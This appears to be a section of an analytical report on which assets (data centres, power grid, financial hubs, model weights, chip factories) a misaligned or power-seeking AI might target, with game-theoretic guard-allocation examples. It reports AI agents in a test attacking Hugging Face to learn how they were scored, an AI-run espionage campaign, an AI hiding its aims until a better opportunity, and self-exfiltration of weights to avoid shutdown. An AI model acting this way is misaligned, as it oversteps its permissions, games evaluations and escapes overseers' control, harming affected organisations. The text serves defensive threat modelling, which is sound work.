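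People can lose control of an organisation's decisions even if no AI is trying to gain power. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise organisations to track over time how many humans belong to their decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form such a group. If three members always follow an AI's advice, the other two can no longer change any decision, although people still hold all five seats. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A conventional list of sites to guard would omit these assets.

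A gradual loss of this kind might be easier to reverse than a takeover by a misaligned AI, because nobody would resist the reversal. But the early signs could look the same. A defender who saw fewer attacks and growing reliance on AI could not tell from those facts alone whether a system was useful or was waiting to take over.

### What the incidents show

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its AI system Claude to do much of the work. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded at some of them. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

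eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose human operators set the high-level goals while the AI divided them into tasks and did up to 90% of the intrusion work. People chose the targets, so the targets reflect the interests of a state. The campaign is evidence that an AI can do much of the work of attacking targets of these kinds, but it provides almost no evidence about which of them a misaligned AI would value.

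The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is closer to the question because nobody told the agents to attack it. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

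The agents wanted information for a task. None of the three purposes required them to seek money, electricity or a lasting base, and the company was valuable to them only because they thought it could help them pass. That belief was partly wrong. The agents expected the scoring system to check how they had reached their answers, but as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up such a check. An attacker's mistaken beliefs can therefore make a target valuable, and a defender who knows the facts may fail to expect the attack. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, similarly suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it.

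This partly answers the objection that AI systems have only short-term goals, because the agents attacked an outside company even though their goal was tied to one test. But their choice of target gives little evidence that such systems already want infrastructure for its own sake or as a step towards long-term power. The evidence is also limited because Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to examine, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigator who wrote the post regards the incident as a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

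Even a perfect account of the Hugging Face incident would not show what the same agents would do elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants investigators to answer about such cases, including whether an agent would have been willing to do worse in different circumstances. An agent that managed a company's servers for a year would have different opportunities from one pursuing a score in a short test, and might come to value other assets.

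Incidents also expose careless systems more readily than careful ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular AI is secretly seeking power. If such an AI would have an 80% chance of giving itself away within a year, a year without incident lowers the chance that this one is seeking power to about 2%. If it would wait for a better opportunity, as the AI in AI 2027 would, and have only a 5% chance of giving itself away, a year without incident lowers that chance only to about 9.5%.

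## Data centres, power grids and financial hubs compared

What a misaligned AI could gain from an asset depends on whether it wants to use the asset, deny it to others or threaten its owner, and on how easily the asset can be replaced. For example, disconnecting a power station does little harm if others nearby can make up the supply. Data centres, power grids and financial hubs differ widely in which of these aims they suit and in how replaceable they are. Officials in the United States already single out parts of the grid and the financial system for protection, based on the harm their loss would cause. That criterion is a better guide to what an AI would target if it wanted to deny assets to others or threaten their owners than if it wanted to use the assets itself.

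### Data centres

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the closest thing to a public ranking of AI data centres. It estimates how much electricity each site's computing hardware can draw. In November 2026 the estimates for the three largest were about 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts. The city of San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average.

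If power is a fair measure of a site's value to an attacker, making the largest site perfectly safe would lower the value of the attacker's best target only from 1,037 to 946, or by 9%. Under the same assumption, the cutoff formula would have one guard spend 40% of his time at the first site, 35% at the second and 25% at the third, which is not far from an equal split. The power estimates are also too rough to rank the sites reliably. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the third site could well be bigger than the first.

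The ranking of data centres also changes quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several different sites have held it. By 2028 the largest planned site should reach about 2,263 megawatts, more than twice the size of today's leader. A defender who ranked sites by value would have to update the ranking at least once a year.

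In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks held 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, equivalent to 5.2 million Nvidia H100 chips out of 20.2 million. If the record for computing capacity at a single site had kept doubling every seven months, the largest site held roughly 3% of the world total.

How much that 3% is worth depends on what the AI would do with it. Copies of a model can run wherever there are chips, so an AI that wanted to run as many copies as possible would do as well with a hundred small sites as with one large site of the same total size. Training a more capable model is easier when more of the chips are in one place, so to an AI that wanted to build its own successor, the few biggest sites would be worth far more than their share of the world's chips. But many users may share a site, and an AI that gained control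 of one user's portion would not control the rest.

An AI that wanted to use a data centre would probably not need physical access to it. Coverage against such an attacker is therefore the chance that the owner notices unauthorised work on its machines and stops it. Fences and guards do not raise that chance, though they do help against an attacker who wants to destroy the site.

### Strikes on data centres in 2026

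Attackers of the second kind appeared in 2026. In early March, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon's cloud division confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged the third, in Bahrain (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). These are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target because such centres might support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on this, and it is not known whether the strikes affected any American military computing.

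Russia and Ukraine then began hitting each other's data centres. Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Yandex, Russia's leading AI and technology company, had confirmed an attack on one of its five large data centres on 8 October. The attack started a fire, and Yandex suspended work at the site, which has tens of thousands of servers. Russia had spent the previous month striking Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications, and one of those attacks cut off the internet for 100,000 households. Within a week of the first Yandex strike, drones had hit Yandex sites three times and then a data centre belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's biggest data centre* (2026) quotes a Sberbank executive who confirmed the attack and said all the bank's services were running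 normally.

Ukraine says it is responding to Russian strikes on its own data sites. The headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) suggests another possible motive, which is to set back Russia's AI plans. Sberbank's services kept running, but its plans may still have been damaged, because the site is due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027. Neither company has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers.

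These cases also give some evidence of how far other facilities can replace a lost data centre. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon expected a slow recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Mint's *Decoded* reports that by September most customers had restarted operations in other regions from backups or copies, but that Amazon could not restore data held only at two of the sites. According to Mint, Yandex's damaged sites housed three supercomputers built with American-designed chips, which Russia has had trouble buying since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A company that can't order more chips may lose the capacity for years, rather than just the time and money needed to replace it.

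Before these strikes, some strategists already expected states to attack data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to gain a decisive lead through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, because they could not let it succeed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think the great powers are already in it. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer bystanders.

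The strikes of 2026 support only the less surprising part of this argument, that governments will bomb data centres in wartime. The attackers hit data centres during wars already under way, and in the Russian and Ukrainian case after months of attacks on refineries, ports and warehouses. Sberbank says that Russian AI developers are six to nine months behind their American and Chinese counterparts, so Ukraine was not stopping a leading AI developer. A government that would bomb a data centre in wartime might still hold back in peacetime, when the strike could start a war.

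If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, protecting data centres has drawbacks that the one-strike game leaves out. Rivals can tolerate a project more easily if they know they could stop it later, so a government that made its data centres very hard to attack might provoke a strike before the protection was finished. The protection would also make the sites harder for others to shut down if the AI inside turned out to be misaligned.

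### The power grid

CIP-014, a physical security standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), includes a test for deciding which parts of the American grid matter most. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), which accompanied a draft revision of the standard, describes the test. An electricity company first lists its transmission stations and substations that meet certain criteria. It then models the network to find which of them, if damaged or out of action, could cause instability, an uncontrolled split of the network, or a cascade in which one failure leads to the next.

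The test mostly measures whether the rest of the network can take over a station's work. If it can, the station stays off the list, however many homes it normally supplies. A member of the drafting team, interviewed in Huntress' *NERC CIP-014 Standard Explained*, says they wanted to cover the most critical substations and control centres rather than all 55,000 transmission substations, partly because of the time and cost of improvements. DAA's *NERC files report on effectiveness on CIP-014 physical security standard* reports that NERC reviewed the standard after several well-publicised attacks on utility sites and advised against widening it.

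Like the cutoff, the rule concentrates protection on a few valuable sites. The cutoff falls as the defender's budget grows, but the rule's threshold is a fixed kind of harm, so the list would stay the same if companies had twice as much to spend. The rule also determines only whether a station is listed, not how much it is worth, and defenders need those values to work out how to divide guards among the listed stations.

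A misaligned AI would have much less reason to seize the grid than to damage it. The largest AI data centre would need about 1,240 megawatts at full load, including Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at the big cloud companies. An AI running there would depend on that electricity, but if it controlled the data centre it would get the electricity too, as long as somebody paid the bill. Controlling the grid would help only if the AI wanted to grow faster than suppliers would connect it, or expected people to cut its power.

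Denying power is worth far more, because nearly everything else runs on electricity. A long regional blackout would also stop payments and data centres once any backup power ran out. The loss of the grid would then include much of what the country would lose from separate attacks on data centres and financial hubs, so adding the three losses together would count some of the harm twice.

In *The Cold War on Terrorism*, Riedman (2017) argues that official lists of critical infrastructure resemble the target list of an enemy air force trying to paralyse a country, whereas terrorists choose crowded, accessible places that will get attention. In a database of about 142,000 terrorist incidents, about 70% of attacks were on private citizens, police, the military and government, and 4.4% were on utilities and telecommunications.

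These counts can't show how much terrorists want to hit the grid, because there are far more people and police stations than large substations, and terrorists may have wanted to attack substations but expected to fail. Riedman's distinction between terrorists and states is still useful. States struck energy sites and data centres in the wars of 2026, which fits his account of them. A misaligned AI would have little use for publicity, so the terrorist record is a poor guide to what it would attack. Riedman also warns that official lists go out of date as demand and technology change, which is a serious problem for anything connected with AI computing.

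### Banks and payment systems

Banks pay each other and settle trades through a small number of shared systems. US law calls their operators financial market utilities. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a council of regulators can designate a utility systemically important if its failure could spread serious credit or cash problems among institutions and threaten the stability of the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Supervision of U.S. Payment, Clearing, and Settlement Systems* records that the council voted unanimously to designate eight utilities on 18 July 2012, and the Federal Reserve's *Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act* gives the same number. Designation lets regulators set standards for how these utilities manage risk.

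A 2013 presidential order also told the Department of Homeland Security to identify individual institutions where a cyber incident could do far-reaching economic damage, according to Brookings' *The future of financial stability and cyber risk*. Eight leading institutions set up a joint centre in 2016 to study risks to the whole system.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, use records of large payments between American institutions to estimate how far trouble at one bank would spread. They suppose that a bank can receive payments for a day but can't send any. If bank B expects 10 from that bank and owes 10 to others, it ends the day 10 short, while the first bank accumulates money it can't send. Eisenbach and colleagues count a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fall far enough below their usual level.

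When an attack hits one of the five most active banks, it impairs only 6% of other institutions on average, but these hold about 38% of bank assets because the biggest banks mostly pay one another. The published version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), puts the share of the network at 31%. In the earlier version, a successful attack on one of the largest banks would severely disrupt almost a tenth of American metropolitan areas.

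Concentration is even greater in the services that banks share. If a firm that serves several large and medium-sized banks failed and all its clients were hit at once, banks with 60% of assets would be impaired on average. A list of the largest banks would miss such a firm, and it would also miss groups of small banks. On 9% of days, Eisenbach and colleagues could find a set of domestic banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, whose joint failure would impair at least one of the largest institutions. For banks under $50 billion, the figure rises to 40%. Each of these banks might fall below any sensible cutoff on its own, so this is another case where several targets are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

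If a payment utility fails, banks can use other channels, but they may have to move much more money. Some utilities offset what banks owe each other, so if bank A owes B 100 and B owes A 90, only 10 has to move. Without the utility, both payments have to go through in full, for a total of 190. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if banks sent such payments through the Federal Reserve's own system instead, they would have to handle extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves.

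In their model, the average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day of an attack to $1 trillion by the fifth. A central bank can lend banks the missing money, but it can't replace missing electricity. The $1 trillion figure indicates how much it might have to lend. Lending is less useful if the attack has damaged the records of who owes what, because somebody then has to reconstruct them. The model leaves out most of what officials would do in an emergency, so its baseline shows how far a failure could spread without intervention.

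An AI that wanted to use the financial system would want money, which buys computing time and people's help. Most human attackers also want money. Eisenbach and colleagues cite a survey in which financially motivated criminals caused 67% of malicious data breaches whose source was known. They also mention the theft of over $100 million from the Bangladesh central bank's New York account in 2016. But a thief's gain depends on the system continuing to work. If payments stopped, an AI with a large balance would lose the use of it, unless it had already spent the money on something it could keep. Investigators can also trace and freeze stolen money.

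### Model weights and chips

Two other assets are more specific to AI. One is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. To a misaligned AI, its own weights might be the most useful asset of all, since the developer couldn't shut down a copy running on machines outside the developer's control. The value is extremely concentrated, because the result of a very expensive training run fits on a few disks that a person could carry.

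Unlike an attack on a building, the theft of model weights leaves the owner's copy intact. The owner loses control of the weights, and recovering the stolen disk doesn't restore it, because the thief may have made other copies. Depriving the owner of the weights is also hard, because the attacker would have to destroy every backup. A defender with good backups should therefore spend almost everything on preventing copying and relatively little on preventing destruction.

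Chip production is also concentrated in a small number of very expensive factories, but an AI that seized them would benefit slowly. A factory would be of little use to an AI that couldn't also run its suppliers and staff, and the chips would take months to reach a data centre. Stopping production would leave the millions of installed chips running but slow everybody's growth, including the AI's own, so it might appeal to an AI that was already ahead and wanted to stay there. The slow supply of new chips has an advantage for people worried about a misaligned AI, because an AI that lost its chips couldn't quickly replace them.

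### What each purpose would make of the list

Whether the attacker can undo the harm matters more for threats than for the other two purposes. A victim has a reason to pay if payment will restore the service, as with ransomware, but much less reason if the asset is already destroyed. Payment systems can stop and restart, so they suit a threat better than a destroyed building does. The table compares the classes, using judgements based on the evidence so far.

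| Asset | Worth to an AI that wants to use it | Worth to an AI that wants to deny it | Usefulness for threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | High, since it runs on them | Moderate, since many users can move elsewhere | Low while the AI needs them itself |
| Power grid | Low while someone else pays the bill | Very high, since other services depend on it | High once the AI has its own supply |
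| Financial hubs | Moderate, since money buys computing time | High for days, then dependent on rescue lending | High, since payments can restart |
| Model weights | Very high, since they allow copies | Low if the owner has backups | Moderate, through the threat of release |
| Chip production | Low at first | Grows over months and years | Moderate, since the harm comes slowly |

Based on the first two columns, a defender who planned only for an AI that wanted resources would rank the grid near the bottom, while one who planned for an AI that wanted to do harm would rank it first.

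### One guard and three assets

An invented example shows how much harm this disagreement can do. A country has one guard for its data centres, financial hubs and power grid, and treats each class as a single target. An AI that wants to use the assets values the data centres at 9, the financial hubs at 6 and the grid at 2. The country would lose 6, 6 and 10 respectively if an attack on them succeeded. The AI attacks once, knows how the guard divides his time, and loses nothing if it fails.

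Suppose the country plans for this AI. The cutoff formula gives the AI an expected gain of 1/(1/9 + 1/6) = 3.6 at the guarded targets, which is more than the grid is worth to it, so the grid needs no guard. The guard spends 60% of his time at the data centres and 40% at the financial hubs, which makes the AI indifferent between the two. The country expects to lose 2.4 if the AI strikes the data centres and 3.6 if it strikes the financial hubs.

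Suppose the country has misjudged the AI, which actually wants to do as much damage as possible. The AI then values each target at what the country would lose, so it attacks the unguarded grid and the country is certain to lose 10.

The country could instead plan for the damaging AI. All three targets are then worth more than the cutoff of 2/(1/6 + 1/6 + 1/10) = 4.6, and the guard spends 23% of his time at the data centres, 23% at the financial hubs and 54% at the grid. The damaging AI can expect to gain at most 4.6 from any target. The AI that wants resources attacks the data centres, where the guard is absent 77% of the time, and the country again expects to lose 4.6. The table also includes an equal split and a compromise.

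| Plan | Data centres | Finance | Grid | Loss if the AI wants to use assets | Loss if the AI wants damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For use | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | at most 3.6 | 10 |
| Equal split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Compromise | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| For damage | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If the AI wants resources, planning for damage raises the country's loss by at least 1.0 compared with planning for use. If the AI wants damage, planning for damage lowers the loss by 5.4. The two mistakes differ in size because the grid, which the country needs most, is the asset the resource-seeking AI values least. If the grid were worth only 3 to the country, planning for use would limit the loss to 3.6 against either kind of AI, and the country would have little reason to hedge. Differences in values matter most for assets that the attacker ranks low and the defender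 ranks high.

As a hedge, the compromise also does better than the equal split against both kinds of AI, although it gives the financial hubs less than half as much of the guard's time as the equal split does. The hubs come second on the first AI's list and tie for second on the country's, so neither AI makes them its first choice as long as the data centres and the grid are attractive enough targets.

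The best plan depends on how likely each kind of AI is. If the country knows the first AI's values well, it can improve the plan for use by moving three points of coverage from the data centres to the financial hubs. The AI then prefers the data centres, and the expected loss against it is 2.6. The country can choose between this adjusted plan, the compromise and the plan for damage. Of these three plans, the adjusted plan is best if the chance that the AI wants damage is below about 20%, the compromise is best between about 20% and 57%, and the plan for damage is best above about 57%.

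At even odds, the country loses 4.5 on average with the compromise. If it could find out which kind of AI it faced before posting the guard, it would lose 3.6 on average. Good evidence about the AI's aims would therefore reduce the average loss by 0.9, more than the country could gain by rearranging the guard's time.

The plan for damage does not depend on such evidence, because it holds the country's expected loss from an attack on any single target to 4.6 or less, whatever the attack's purpose. The official American rankings under CIP-014 and the designation of financial utilities also judge an asset by the harm its loss would do. They would be a reasonable starting point for defence against a misaligned AI, even if it wanted something other than damage.

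But a plan of this kind needs an accurate estimate of every loss, and the estimate for data centres is probably the least certain. An AI that gained a large amount of computing power could be more dangerous in every later attack, and a figure of 6 may leave that out. If the country raised the figure to 15, the plan for damage would give the data centres 60% of the guard's time, the grid 40% and the financial hubs none. The AI that wanted resources would then attack the financial hubs, and the country would expect to lose 6 to either kind of AI.
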